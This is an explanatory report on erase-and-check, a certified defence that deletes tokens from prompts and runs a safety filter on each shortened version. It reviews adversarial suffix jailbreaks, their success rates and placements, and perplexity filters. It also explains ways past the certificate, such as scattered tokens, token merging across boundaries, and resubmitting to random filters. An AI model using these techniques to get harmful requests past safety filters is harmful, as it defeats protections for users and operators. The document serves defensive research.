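# Certified defences against adversarial token insertions: erasing subsets of tokens and checking what remains

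## What the defence does and which attacks it answers

Erase-and-check screens requests to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It defends against one kind of attack, in which someone adds text to a harmful request so that the usual safety measures fail to detect that it is harmful. The method systematically deletes parts of the request, runs a safety check on each shortened version, and rejects the request if any version fails. Its designers proved a minimum detection rate for attacks up to a fixed size, a guarantee that most defences for language models lack.

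### Tokens, filters and jailbreaks

A language model reads text in units called tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. In English, it averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so 20 tokens are about 15 words. Different models divide the same text differently, so a limit stated in tokens is precise only once the defence's builder has chosen the program that divides the text.

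Developers guard against harmful requests by training the model to refuse them, and they can also put a safety filter in front of the model. A safety filter is a classifier, a program that labels a text as harmful or not harmful. It can be a small model trained on examples of both kinds, or a general-purpose language model instructed to label texts.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a jailbreak as "a direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs" (NIST, 2025), where "direct" means that the attacker is the person using the system. In some jailbreaks, a person writes a misleading scenario by hand. Erase-and-check is aimed at jailbreaks in which a program searches for a string of tokens to attach to the request.

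Extra tokens can help an attacker even when the harmful request is still there word for word, because a model computes its response from the whole text and tokens in one place can change how it processes the rest. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) measured this in a small chat model, Qwen 1.8B, by tracking a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with refusing. Across 128 harmful instructions, the pattern was strong, and it stayed strong when the researchers appended random tokens. When they appended a suffix found by a search, the pattern weakened to about the level for harmless instructions, so the effect depended on which tokens were added. This was one suffix on one small model, but *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) gives a compatible explanation: effective suffixes dominate the model's attention, the mechanism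 by which it weighs tokens against one another, at the expense of the rest of the prompt.

A separate filter has the same weakness. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), which introduced erase-and-check, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues ran an automated search for tokens that would get harmful prompts past their own filter. The filter flagged every harmful prompt in the test when no tokens were added, but adding twelve tokens from the search to the end of each prompt reduced its detection rate to zero.

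### The suffix attacks of 2023

Attacks of this sort became a practical concern in July 2023. Hand-written jailbreaks were already common, but each took human effort, and earlier attempts to automate the work had mostly failed. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a program that finds a string of 20 tokens to place after a harmful request, leaving the request unchanged. The same string could work for many different requests. The program needed access to a model's internals, which openly available models provide, but the strings it found also worked on commercial models whose internals the researchers could not access.

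The paper's introduction gave an attack success rate (the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer) of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's main models. Kumar and colleagues, among others, later attributed this figure to suffixes of only 20 tokens. The detailed results, which cover 388 harmful requests, are more complicated.

| What the attacker added | Success on GPT-3.5 | Success on GPT-4 |
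|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% |
| One suffix (best result) | 47.4% | 34.5% |
| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% |
| Several suffixes in turn, counting any success | 86.6% | 46.9% |

A single short suffix got an answer from GPT-3.5 a little less than half the time, and the highest rates required a longer suffix or repeated attempts. Three suffixes of the standard length total about 60 tokens (calculated here, not reported in the paper), so a defence that covers 20 added tokens would not cover them. The attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude 2 in at most 2.1% of cases. All of these models have long been superseded, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but NIST still lists optimised prefixes and suffixes, and their transfer from open models to closed ones, among current attack techniques.

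### Filters tuned to one symptom

The suffixes of 2023 looked like gibberish, so the first defences tried to detect them using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. A run of unrelated word fragments has a higher perplexity than a normal sentence. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated about 1,400 prompts with machine-made suffixes and found that nearly 90% of them had a perplexity above 1,000. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set a threshold just high enough to let through a collection of harmful requests without suffixes. In tests with five models, at most 1% of the prompts with suffixes got through.

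This is close to perfect as a detector of that particular attack, but it also blocks harmless prompts. The filters of Jain and colleagues stopped between 6% and 9% of them on average, depending on the version, and the researchers thought that losing about one query in ten would be untenable in practice. Alon and Kamfonas saw that such errors happen because computer code, mathematics, misspellings and languages other than English can all look improbable. Some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. They removed most of these errors by also taking the prompt's length into account, but their improved detector still missed all 23 hand-written jailbreaks in its test set, because these read like normal prose.

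When Jain and colleagues made an automated attack's search favour probable text, the tools of the time could rarely find a suffix that was both probable and effective. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2023), however, presented an automated attack whose added text was readable and passed perplexity filters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which deals with hostile instructions hidden in material that a model processes, also found in tests on Google's Gemini models that a perplexity filter worked very well against an attack made of unreadable tokens but poorly against a readable one.

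Jain and colleagues recount how, in image recognition, attackers had already defeated one detection method after another, even when the defenders kept the detector's parameters secret. Kumar and colleagues concluded that a defence should not depend on any feature of known attacks, since the next attack may not share it.

### Erasing the added tokens

Erase-and-check deletes tokens from a prompt to recover the harmful request, which is still intact somewhere inside it. What the added tokens look like doesn't matter. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, six nonsense words follow a forbidden request. Each word counts as one token, and the erase budget, the largest number of tokens the defence erases at once, is ten. The defence runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed ten. Removing exactly six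 leaves the original request, so if the filter flags that request on its own, the defence rejects the prompt. The defender does not have to know how many tokens the attacker added, or which ones. Deleting more than six cuts into the request and may leave text that looks innocent, but a single flag is enough to reject the prompt.

The same reasoning applies when the attacker inserts the tokens as a block elsewhere in the request or scatters them through it, provided the defence deletes the matching sets of tokens.

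Aounon Kumar, Chirag Agarwal, Suraj Srinivas, Aaron Jiaxun Li, Soheil Feizi and Himabindu Lakkaraju, of Harvard University and the University of Maryland, proposed the method in September 2023, about two months after the suffix attacks appeared. The Conference on Language Modeling accepted their paper in 2024. In the University of Maryland's *UMD and Harvard Researchers Develop Robust Defense Against Malicious AI Prompts*, Feizi called it "the first provable defense against adversarial prompts" but acknowledged that it had "some efficiency issues".

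Many jailbreaks fall outside its reach. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, use the term "semantic" for jailbreaks written in fluent language in which no compact group of tokens carries the attack. A role-play scenario is one example. Another is a goal that the attacker splits over several messages, each harmless when read alone. Deleting tokens from such a prompt does not bring back a plainly worded harmful request, because the attacker never wrote one. (Parts of the same paper describe erase-and-check as a majority vote that handles only suffixes. Neither description is right: one flag decides the matter, and the method has versions for other positions.)

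The two kinds of attack can also occur together. When Zou and colleagues' suffixes failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, a team member reworded those requests, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them then succeeded. Erasing the suffix from such a prompt recovers the reworded request rather than the original, so the defence catches the attack only if the filter flags the new wording.

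### A certificate and a test score

The perplexity filters had excellent scores against the attacks their designers tried. Those scores only measure performance against those attacks, and an attacker who knows about the defence will try something else. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated set can push detection below a stated level. The set includes attacks nobody has invented yet, as long as they fit its description.

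In its simplest form, erase-and-check defends against every possible string of up to a given number of tokens added to the end of a harmful request. No test could try them all, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, for example, allows about 3.5 × 10^89 different strings of 20 tokens. The defence does not need to try them, because the same few deletions remove any such string, whatever tokens the attacker chose.

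The stated level is the rate at which the filter detects the same harmful requests with nothing added. Evaluators still have to measure this rate on a sample of requests. The certificate lets them do so instead of testing the defence against every possible suffix, which would be impossible. It gives no assurance about how many harmless prompts the defence will reject.

Few defences offer guarantees of this kind. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) places erase-and-check in this small group, separate from methods supported only by experiments. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) says that most defences in the field still have only experimental support.

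### What a builder has to decide

Zou and colleagues observed in 2023 that developers of image-recognition systems almost never used the best available defences against adversarial inputs, because these defences required too much computation, made the systems worse at their normal work, and covered only a narrowly defined attack. Erase-and-check is likely to have all three problems in some form.

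The builder first has to decide whether an attacker may add tokens only at the end of a request, in one block anywhere, or scattered through it, and how many. These choices determine which deletions the defence must make and what the guarantee covers. The filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests sets the level of the guarantee. The builder can then count how often the filter has to run for each prompt, estimate the delay, and measure how many harmless prompts the defence rejects, since every additional reduced prompt (a copy with some tokens erased) is another chance of a false alarm. If the full procedure is too slow, the builder can check only some of the reduced prompts, which is faster but gives up the certificate. Testing matters more for this version, because its record against actual attacks is the only evidence that it works. Rival defences alter a prompt many times and decide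 by vote.

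## Deciding where the added tokens may sit

A version of erase-and-check that only trims tokens from the end of a prompt does not remove adversarial tokens added at the front. The designer therefore starts by defining an attack set, which contains every prompt an attacker could make from a harmful request under fixed limits on where tokens can be added and how many.

### The attack sets

Let P be the harmful request, written as a sequence of tokens, and let + join two sequences. Kumar and colleagues define four sets. The table illustrates them with a five-token request, A B C D E, and two added tokens, x and y. The pieces P₁, P₂ and so on always join to give P, and some may be empty.

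| Attack set | Form of the prompt | Attacker's limit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix insertion | P + α | α has at most l tokens | A B C D E x y |
| Block insertion | P₁ + α + P₂ | α has at most l tokens | A B x y C D E |
| Insertion of k blocks | P₁ + α₁ + P₂ + … + αₖ + Pₖ₊₁ | each block has at most l tokens | x A B C D E y |
| Scattered insertion | P₁ + τ₁ + P₂ + … + τₘ + Pₘ₊₁ | at most l single tokens in total | A x B C y D E |

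The attacker may add any tokens but must keep all of the request's tokens in their original order. Replacing C with another word produces a prompt outside all four sets, because deleting tokens cannot restore C. Kumar and colleagues leave attacks that change the request itself to future work.

For the same limit l, every suffix insertion is a block insertion with P₂ empty, and every block insertion is a scattered insertion whose added tokens are adjacent. The reverse doesn't hold, as the examples in the table show. Insertion of k blocks has two limits, the number of blocks k and the length l of each block. With k = 1 it is block insertion, and with l = 1 it is scattered insertion of up to k tokens. In general, every insertion of k blocks is a scattered insertion of up to k × l tokens.

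These relations depend on how many tokens may be added as well as where. Scattered insertion of up to two tokens does not include a suffix of 20, so a defence against "the most general attack" with a small token limit can fail to cover the simplest attack with a larger one.

The term "infusion" can also mislead. Kumar and colleagues use it for scattered insertion, but in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) an "infusion attack" means instructions hidden in documents or other material that a model reads. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests such attacks on software agents, placing the hidden text before, after or inside the material, or replacing part of the material with it. Position matters in these attacks too, but the harm comes from the added text rather than the user's task. Erasing the added text therefore leaves no harmful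 prompt for erase-and-check to detect, so its guarantee does not apply.

### The matching deletions

For suffix insertion, the procedure runs as follows.

```
erase_and_check(prompt, d):
    if the filter flags prompt: reject
    for each S = the last i tokens of prompt, i = 1 to d:
        if the filter flags prompt without S: reject
    accept
```

The other versions change only the line that begins with "for".

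| Attack set | Procedure | New line |
|---|---|---|
| Block insertion | Window erasing | for each S = a run of 1 to d adjacent tokens |
| Insertion of k blocks | k-block erasing | for each S = up to k runs, each of 1 to d tokens |
| Scattered insertion | Subset erasing | for each S = any 1 to d tokens, adjacent or not |

If the attacker stays within the limit and d is at least l, one of the sets S is exactly the set of added tokens, so the filter checks P itself.

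The correct index ranges for an implementation are in the paper's section on insertion attacks, where a window starts at token s and ends between s and s + d − 1, so it contains one to d tokens. In the paper's introduction, the window ends at s + 1 at the earliest. Read literally, that range would skip nearly all single-token deletions and leave a one-token attack in the middle of a prompt uncovered. The code also has to cut off windows that run past the end of the prompt, which otherwise produce duplicates.

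### A seven-token example

Suppose the attacker sends A x B C y D E and the erase budget is 2. (The counts in this example are calculated here, not reported in the paper.)

Suffix erasing checks three texts: A x B C y D, A x B C y, and the full prompt. All three still contain both added tokens, and it has removed only tokens from the request.

Window erasing checks 14 texts: the full prompt, the seven with one token missing, and the six with two neighbouring tokens missing. The two closest to the original request are A B C y D E, which leaves out x, and A x B C D E, which leaves out y. A good filter may well flag one of these, since each contains the whole request and only one added token. But this isn't guaranteed, because the attacker could look for tokens that work even when one of them is erased.

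Subset erasing checks 29 texts in total, made up of the full prompt, the seven texts with one token missing, and the 21 texts with two tokens missing, whether or not the two are neighbours. One of those 21 texts omits x and y, which leaves A B C D E.

The same count shows how much each procedure covers. Two added tokens can occupy 21 different pairs of positions in a seven-token prompt.

| Procedure, with d = 2 | Texts checked | Recovers the request here | Pairs of positions covered |
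|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix erasing | 3 | No | 1 of 21 |
| Window erasing | 14 | No | 6 of 21 |
| Subset erasing | 29 | Yes | 21 of 21 |

A larger budget does not let window erasing recover the original prompt from A x B C y D E. Any window that contains both x and y also contains B and C, so erasing it leaves at most A D E. If B and C were the words that made the request harmful, nothing harmful is left for the filter to flag. With a budget of seven, window erasing tries all 28 runs in the prompt, and none of them leaves A B C D E.

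### Between one window and every subset

Two-block erasing removes two runs of tokens at once and keeps whatever lies between them. With one token per block, it can remove x and y and leave B and C in place. At that block size, it checks the same 29 texts on this prompt as subset erasing with a budget of two, because two one-token blocks can be any two tokens.

The difference appears with longer blocks. If each block can have up to two tokens, two-block erasing removes up to four tokens and checks 64 versions of the seven-token prompt. Subset erasing with a budget of four checks 99. Two-block erasing skips the 35 versions where the missing tokens do not fit into two runs of at most two. The gap becomes very large on longer prompts. Kumar and colleagues put the growth at about (nd)^k for k blocks of up to d tokens each in a prompt of n tokens, compared with n^d for subset erasing, where d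 is the total budget.

Two-block erasing is suited to attacks that add a lot of text in a few places, while subset erasing is suited to attacks that add a few tokens in many places. In block modes, the length limit applies to each block separately, so when Kumar and colleagues tried two blocks with a limit of six tokens, the defence could erase 12 tokens in all.

A builder is not restricted to the sets in the paper. Suppose attackers add one run of tokens, either at the front or at the end. It is then enough to erase up to d tokens from the front or up to d from the end, which takes 2d + 1 texts, five in the example. If they may use both ends at once, the defence has to combine the two deletions, and the number rises to (d + 1)², or nine. Neither procedure recovers A x B C y D E, but each covers its own attack set for the same reason as the others: the exact set of added tokens is on the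 list. (These two variants are worked out here.)

### Tokens in theory, text in practice

In the attack sets, a prompt is a sequence of tokens, but the defence receives text and has to divide it into tokens itself. This often does no harm. If an attacker inserts tokens in the middle of "garden", the prompt may contain "gar", the added tokens, and "den". As Kumar and colleagues point out, once the defence has erased the added tokens, it turns the rest back into text before passing it to the filter, so the filter receives "garden" again.

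Merging is harder to deal with. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing how well language models withstand attacks, warns that tokens can merge across the border between a request and an added suffix, and that testing the suffix on its own misses this. An attack may then rely on a sequence of tokens that no typed text can produce. For the defender, the problem is that a merged token can contain parts of both the request and the attack. If a request ends in "cat" and the added text begins with "alog", the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) may treat "catalog" as one token. Erasing it removes the end of the request, and keeping it leaves part of the attack in place. Strictly, then, the guarantee covers only added text that the defence's own tokenizer separates cleanly from the request. A robust filter may tolerate such a small error, but a builder should test this on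 real prompts.

Characters scattered inside words cause more trouble. Many tokenizers attach a space to the letter that follows it, so a word with spaces between its letters may have no separate "space" tokens to erase, and the defence can't close the gaps by deleting letters. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta's documentation for a small classifier that detects attempts to override a model's instructions, reports that the developers modified the tokenizer to resist inserted whitespace and fragmented tokens. It is better to fix the problem there than in the erasing step, because cleaning the text once takes almost no compute, whereas every extra character in the erase budget multiplies the number of deletions to check. Meta still lists attacks designed to bypass the classifier as a limitation.

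### Where published attacks put their tokens

In 2023, Kumar and colleagues knew of automated attacks that added a suffix or inserted a block of tokens, but none that scattered tokens through the prompt. They included scattered insertion to show that their method could handle attacks that might appear later. Researchers have since tried adding tokens in most of the available positions.

In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran the best-known suffix attack of 2023 on five openly available chat models, using 100 harmful requests and placing the run of added tokens either before or after the request. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack succeeded more often with the tokens before the request (60%) than after it (45%). Placing them after the request worked better on the other four models, with 94% success against 71% on Mistral-7B and a difference of one to eight points on the remaining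 three.

They also took tokens that the attack had produced for one position and tried them in the other. Suffixes made on Llama 2 succeeded against Vicuna for 24% of the requests when left at the end, and for 73% when a success in either position counted. Counting both positions can only raise the rate, but an increase this large means that at least 49% of the requests succeeded with the tokens at the front, about twice the rate for the position they were designed for. All five models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems. But an attacker can still move a finished suffix to the front with no extra work, and the guarantee from suffix erasing does not cover tokens placed there.

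The weakest position also depends on the kind of model. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports a test on a small classifier that sorts film reviews. Ten added tokens succeeded in 97% of cases when placed at the end of the text, 58% when placed nine-tenths of the way through, and 26% when placed at the front. This classifier bases its prediction on the last position, which earlier tokens can affect only indirectly. A safety filter with the same design may also be most vulnerable at the end. But an attacker has to get past both the filter and the chat model behind it, and the best position for the attack may differ between the two.

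Attackers can also scatter tokens in practice. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) spread added tokens over several positions in a request and tested the resulting prompts against a range of defences, including two forms of erase-and-check. Suffix erasing with a budget of 20 stopped every attack that kept its tokens at the end. When the same attacks scattered their tokens, they succeeded 52% to 66% of the time, depending on the attack. This is expected from the definitions, since suffix erasing can remove a token near the front only after deleting everything that follows it.

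Jeong and colleagues label the second form "infusion" in their results, and 64% to 82% of the scattered attacks succeeded against it. No certificate applied, because the defence tried only 20 randomly chosen deletions for each prompt, each of at most two tokens, and the examples they print contain many more than two added tokens. The results therefore do not show that subset erasing itself fails. The sampled version also let through 22% to 38% of the ordinary suffix attacks, all of which plain suffix erasing had stopped.

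A perplexity filter stopped all the attacks in the same test, whether or not the tokens were scattered. Scattering the tokens had not made them look less like gibberish. A developer worried about this attack could therefore add a perplexity filter with little overhead, if its known weaknesses are acceptable.

Other attacks mix a request with far more text than any erase budget allows. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes improved filters for deployed systems, reports that attackers got past an earlier generation of filters by breaking a harmful request into pieces and spreading them through harmless material, for example as functions in a codebase. This resembles scattered insertion, but the added tokens are the codebase. Even if the defence could erase all of it, the remaining pieces might not form a sentence that a filter recognises.

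Very long additions can require too many checks even when their positions are simple. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), a comparison of safety classifiers, includes tests with 1,000, 4,000 or 16,000 tokens of harmless filler split into two blocks, one at each end of a request. With 500 tokens on each side, trying every combination of erasures from the two ends would take about 250,000 checks (calculated for this report).

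### Choosing a set

The interface rarely gives a reason to assume that adversarial tokens will come at the end, since someone typing into a chat box can add text anywhere in the message. The user usually does not control how the application combines that message with its own instructions. The defence should therefore examine the user's text before the application adds anything. In the combined prompt, a suffix at the end of the user's message may sit in the middle, where suffix erasing misses it.

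Only evidence about where attacks place their tokens can therefore justify allowing for a narrow set of positions. In 2023, the known attacks supported suffix erasing, but that support no longer holds because a suffix can easily be moved to the front. A single block at either end now seems the minimum a defence should cover. Window erasing is safer because it also covers a block in the middle.

Whether to use subset erasing is harder to decide. It is the only one of these procedures that covers tokens in arbitrary positions, but the number of checks grows so fast that Kumar and colleagues stopped their experiments with it at six erased tokens. The suffix attacks of 2023 used 20. Whether a guarantee against six scattered tokens justifies the computation depends on whether that many can get a harmful request past the filter. If successful attacks on that filter need 15, the certificate covers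 only attacks that would have failed anyway, and the computing time is better used for longer windows or two-block erasing. If three or four are enough, subset erasing protects against attacks that could otherwise succeed.

A builder can find this out by attacking the chosen filter without the erasing step and recording how detection changes with the number of added tokens in each arrangement (front, end, middle and scattered). Such tests can show that a small number of tokens is dangerous but not that it is safe, because a better search may succeed where the tested one failed. The attacks should target the filter the builder intends to use, since the results for film reviews and chat models show that the best position on one model can be a poor one on another.

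## Proving the guarantee and reading it correctly

When the deletions match the attack set, the guarantee follows from a short proof. But the resulting percentage is easy to misread, and the proof relies on an assumption about tokens that does not always hold for real text.

### The theorem and its proof

Let F(X) be 1 if the safety filter flags a text X and 0 if it doesn't. Let EC(X) be 1 if erase-and-check rejects X and 0 if it accepts. For suffix insertion, Kumar and colleagues prove that

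E[EC(P + α)] ≥ E[F(P)] for every suffix α with |α| ≤ d.

E is the average over harmful requests P from a population, which can be a dataset, and |α| is the number of tokens in the suffix. The guarantee is that the defence rejects attacked requests at least as often as the filter flags the same requests with nothing added.

Suppose first that the filter is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer for the same text.

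1. The attacker sends P + α, where α has j tokens and j is at most d.
2. The defence checks the prompt with its last i tokens removed, for every i from 0 to d. When i equals j, what remains is P.
3. If the filter flags P, the defence rejects the prompt, because one flag is enough. So if F(P) = 1, then EC(P + α) = 1.
4. If F(P) = 0, the inequality EC(P + α) ≥ F(P) holds anyway, because EC is never below 0.
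5. The inequality holds for each request, so it also holds for the average.

The only property of α that the proof uses is its length. The proof also applies to each request separately, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker chooses a different suffix for each request with full knowledge of the filter and the defence.

A general-purpose language model used as a filter may give different answers to the same text. Let p(P) be the probability that it flags P. The defence rejects the prompt whenever the filter flags P, and other checks can only add rejections, so the probability of rejection is at least p(P), even if the checks aren't independent. If the procedure stops at an earlier flag and never reaches P, it has already rejected the prompt.

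Randomness matters when an attacker can try again. If a filter flags a certain request 92% of the time, someone who submits the same attacked prompt ten times could have up to a 57% chance of getting it through at least once (calculated here, assuming independent runs). A deterministic filter doesn't have this weakness, and neither does a random one if the system stores and reuses its answers.

Only step 2 depends on where the added tokens sit. Window, k-block and subset erasing each try every deletion that their own attack set requires, so the same proof covers them. For k blocks, the defence must also try removing fewer than k runs, since an implementation that always removed two separate runs would miss an attack that adds a single token. The proof works for any attack set as long as the original request is always among the texts checked. One such text is enough under the any-flag rule,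 whereas a majority-vote defence needs most of its altered copies to be classified correctly.

### Why every length has to be checked

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that always deletes the last two tokens. If the request is A B C D E, the defence leaves A B C.

| Prompt received | Text after the deletion |
|---|---|
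| A B C D E | A B C |
| A B C D E x | A B C D |
| A B C D E x y | A B C D E |
| A B C D E x y z | A B C D E x |

The defence recovers the request perfectly only when the attacker adds exactly two tokens. Since the attacker chooses the length, a guarantee for that one length offers very little protection. Chen and colleagues conclude that a certificate against suffixes must hold for every length up to its limit.

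Erase-and-check meets this requirement only if it checks every erasure length from zero up to the budget. With a budget of 20, checking only even lengths would reduce the number of texts from 21 to 11, but an attacker could then add 19 tokens and no check would recover the original request. Length zero must be included because some people will send the harmful request unchanged.

### What the percentage means

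Certified accuracy is the filter's measured detection rate on harmful requests with nothing added, so computing it requires no attack data. Kumar and colleagues obtained 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small trained classifier. These figures are lower bounds. The defence may detect more harmful prompts under a particular attack, because the filter may also flag reduced prompts that still contain some added tokens or have lost some of the request.

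Certified accuracy does not fall as the erase budget d grows. Kumar and colleagues explain that they didn't plot it against d because all the bars would have the same height. A larger budget extends the same percentage to a larger set of attacks, but it also increases running time and false alarms. The paper's remark that certified accuracy "remains the same for all adversarial sequence lengths" therefore holds only if d is at least as large as the number of tokens in the attack. With d fixed at 20, for example, the certificate does not cover a suffix of 21 tokens.

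A filter that flags every text has a certified accuracy of 100% but makes the system useless, so high certified accuracy alone doesn't make a filter good.

The percentage is also an average over requests, even though the theorem allows for the worst possible suffix. With a deterministic filter, the certificate protects exactly those requests that the filter flags when nothing has been added to them. If it flags 92 out of 100, the other eight have no guarantee at any budget, and an attacker may not need to add anything to them. Real attackers also choose their requests, and someone who tries many topics and phrasings will tend to find ones the filter misses, so the certificate does not mean that a determined attacker fails 92% of the time.

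The measured rate also may not carry over to a different population. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a statistical certificate for filters built from language models. A change in the mix of attacks, the users or the model can invalidate that certificate, and it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the filter. By contrast, the inequality for erase-and-check holds for any population and any adaptive attack within the set, but the rate on its right-hand side is estimated from a sample. If the sample contains blunt one-sentence requests and real users send long, indirect ones, the inequality still holds, but the evaluator has measured the rate for the wrong population.

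### When the defence divides the text afresh

The defence receives text and tokenises it itself, so the guarantee also requires that at least one permitted deletion from the resulting tokens leaves the exact text of the request.

An insertion that splits "garden" meets this condition only because the defence turns the remaining pieces back into text. If a builder skipped that conversion to save time and passed the pieces straight to the filter, the detection rate measured on ordinary text might no longer apply, because models can respond differently to the same words when the division into tokens changes. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) reports that an attack that changed only this division succeeded in 40% of cases against OLMo-2-7B, an openly available model, and in 2% after training designed to prevent it.

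Small differences in the text matter for the same reason. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) uses a GPT-2 prompt to illustrate the problems a single trailing space can cause. If the defence trims spaces before filtering, the evaluator should also trim them when measuring the filter.

Most language models form tokens with byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges shorter pieces of text. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) shows that, with this method, cutting whole tokens off the end of a text leaves the same tokens that the shorter text would have on its own. So if the border between the request and the suffix falls between two tokens, suffix erasing restores the request's original tokens as well as its text.

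The problem arises when a token straddles that border, as "catalog" does. *TokTier* (2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1's tokenizer, in which "pipe" and "line" are two tokens when tokenized separately but "pipeline" is one. Suppose "Describe the pipe" stands in for a harmful request, and the attacker appends "line x y" without a space. If the other words are one token each, suffix erasing produces these texts.

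| Tokens erased | Text checked |
|---|---|
| 0 | Describe the pipeline x y |
| 1 | Describe the pipeline x |
| 2 | Describe the pipeline |
| 3 | Describe the |

None of the erased versions is "Describe the pipe". Neither a larger budget nor subset erasing helps, because no token contains "pipe" without "line". Step 2 of the proof therefore fails, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the filter will flag "Describe the pipeline", though it may still do so.

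Punctuation can merge too. In *Debugging code world models* (2026), the characters "-." form one token on their own, but that token doesn't occur when the tokenizer divides "a-.-.b". The effect can also spread. *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding* (2026) constructs vocabularies in which one character added at the front shifts the division by as many tokens as there are merging rules. Changing how the request is divided does no harm in itself, since its text stays the same, but it matters whether each end of the added text falls on a token boundary.

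Token boundaries often fall where the added text begins and ends. Modern tokenizers first cut the text into short pieces, usually according to a fixed pattern, and then form tokens within each piece. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) notes that no token can cross from one piece into the next. If the added text begins and ends where the tokenizer cuts, the defence can remove it cleanly and the guarantee applies in full. But *SuperBPE* (2025), discussing the border between a prompt and a model's continuation, calls this only a partial remedy, because it depends on the cut falling in the right place. An attacker who knows about the defence can leave out the space before the added text, so that the tokenizer may not cut there.

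Joining the texts may make the attack harder to build. Chen and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct behind a perplexity filter and succeeded in 88% of cases when the tokens used in the search matched those the model received, but in only 9% when they did not. The joined word may also change the request for the chat model, which now receives "pipeline" too. Neither obstacle is certain to stop the attack. Chen and colleagues overcame the first by keeping the tokens consistent throughout the search, and a chat model can often recover the intended word from a slightly altered one.

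One repair is to erase characters instead of tokens. Any added text is then a set of whole units, so the proof applies again with the limit stated in characters. The table compares the number of texts to check for a 16-token request, close to the average in Kumar and colleagues' harmful dataset, at four characters per token. (The counts are calculated here.)

| Procedure and size of the attack | Erasing tokens | Erasing characters |
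|---|---|---|
| Suffix erasing, 20 tokens or 80 characters | 21 | 81 |
| Window erasing, 20 tokens or 80 characters | 531 | 8,361 |
| Subset erasing, 3 tokens or 12 characters | 1,160 | more than 10¹³ |

The repair takes a manageable amount of computation for suffixes, much more for windows, and an infeasible amount for scattered tokens. Even for suffixes, 80 characters will not cover every string of 20 tokens, because tokens only average four characters and an attacker can choose longer ones. With window or subset erasing, it seems more sensible to accept that the certificate covers only cleanly separated text.

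The tokenizer also affects how many tokens an attack contains. The same harmful requests average 16.05 tokens with Llama's tokenizer and 15.45 with the one for DistilBERT, the small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained. The difference may be larger for gibberish. A suffix built from 20 of the chat model's tokens may be more than 20 tokens long in the defence's own tokenizer, and the defence's count is the one to compare with d.

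### What lies outside the theorem

Other attacks fall outside the guarantee however the defence divides the text.

| What the attacker does | Why the proof fails |
|---|---|
| Rewords the request | Deletion can recover only the new wording, which the filter may not flag |
| Replaces some of its tokens | Deletion cannot put the original tokens back |
| Adds more than d tokens | No permitted deletion removes all of them |
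| Splits the request over several messages | No single prompt contains the whole request |

Certificates exist for some of these changes. *AdaptDel* (2025), for example, uses random deletions to certify classifiers against a limited number of inserted, deleted or replaced tokens. Rewording is harder to certify against because there is no obvious way to measure how far a paraphrase is from the original.

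The theorem also covers only the filter's decision, not the protected chat model's response. The model might refuse a harmful prompt that gets past the filter, and it might have refused many of the prompts the filter stops. Kumar and colleagues compare their certified rate of 92% with GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmful prompts, which they say a 20-token suffix can reduce to 16%. The first figure is a guaranteed detection rate for a filter, and the second reflects a chat model's refusals under a particular attack, so the gap between them does not measure how many harmful answers the defence would prevent.

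Added words can also make a harmful text harmless. Chen and colleagues give the example of a dangerous question followed by an instruction not to answer it, which a reader could reasonably consider benign. More ordinarily, a moderator might paste in a threatening message and ask, "Does this break our rules?" If the filter flags the message and the question fits within the budget, erase-and-check will certainly reject the prompt, so the guarantee produces a false alarm. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that certificates against suffixes should not extend to very long ones.

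Kumar and colleagues offer no certificate against the reverse attack, in which added text makes a harmless prompt look harmful. They think users are unlikely to want their own prompts rejected. This is reasonable when the user writes the whole prompt, but less so when the prompt includes a web page or email from someone else, who may want to block the user's request.

### Whether certificates mislead

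Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified defences may provide "more security theater than actual security". They focus mainly on classifiers that come with a radius, a distance within which no change to an input can alter the label. Such a radius doesn't show that the label is correct. If someone has already attacked the input, the radius can certify the wrong label. Their example is a classifier that gives every input the same label with the same confidence, which is useless even though it has a certificate for every input.

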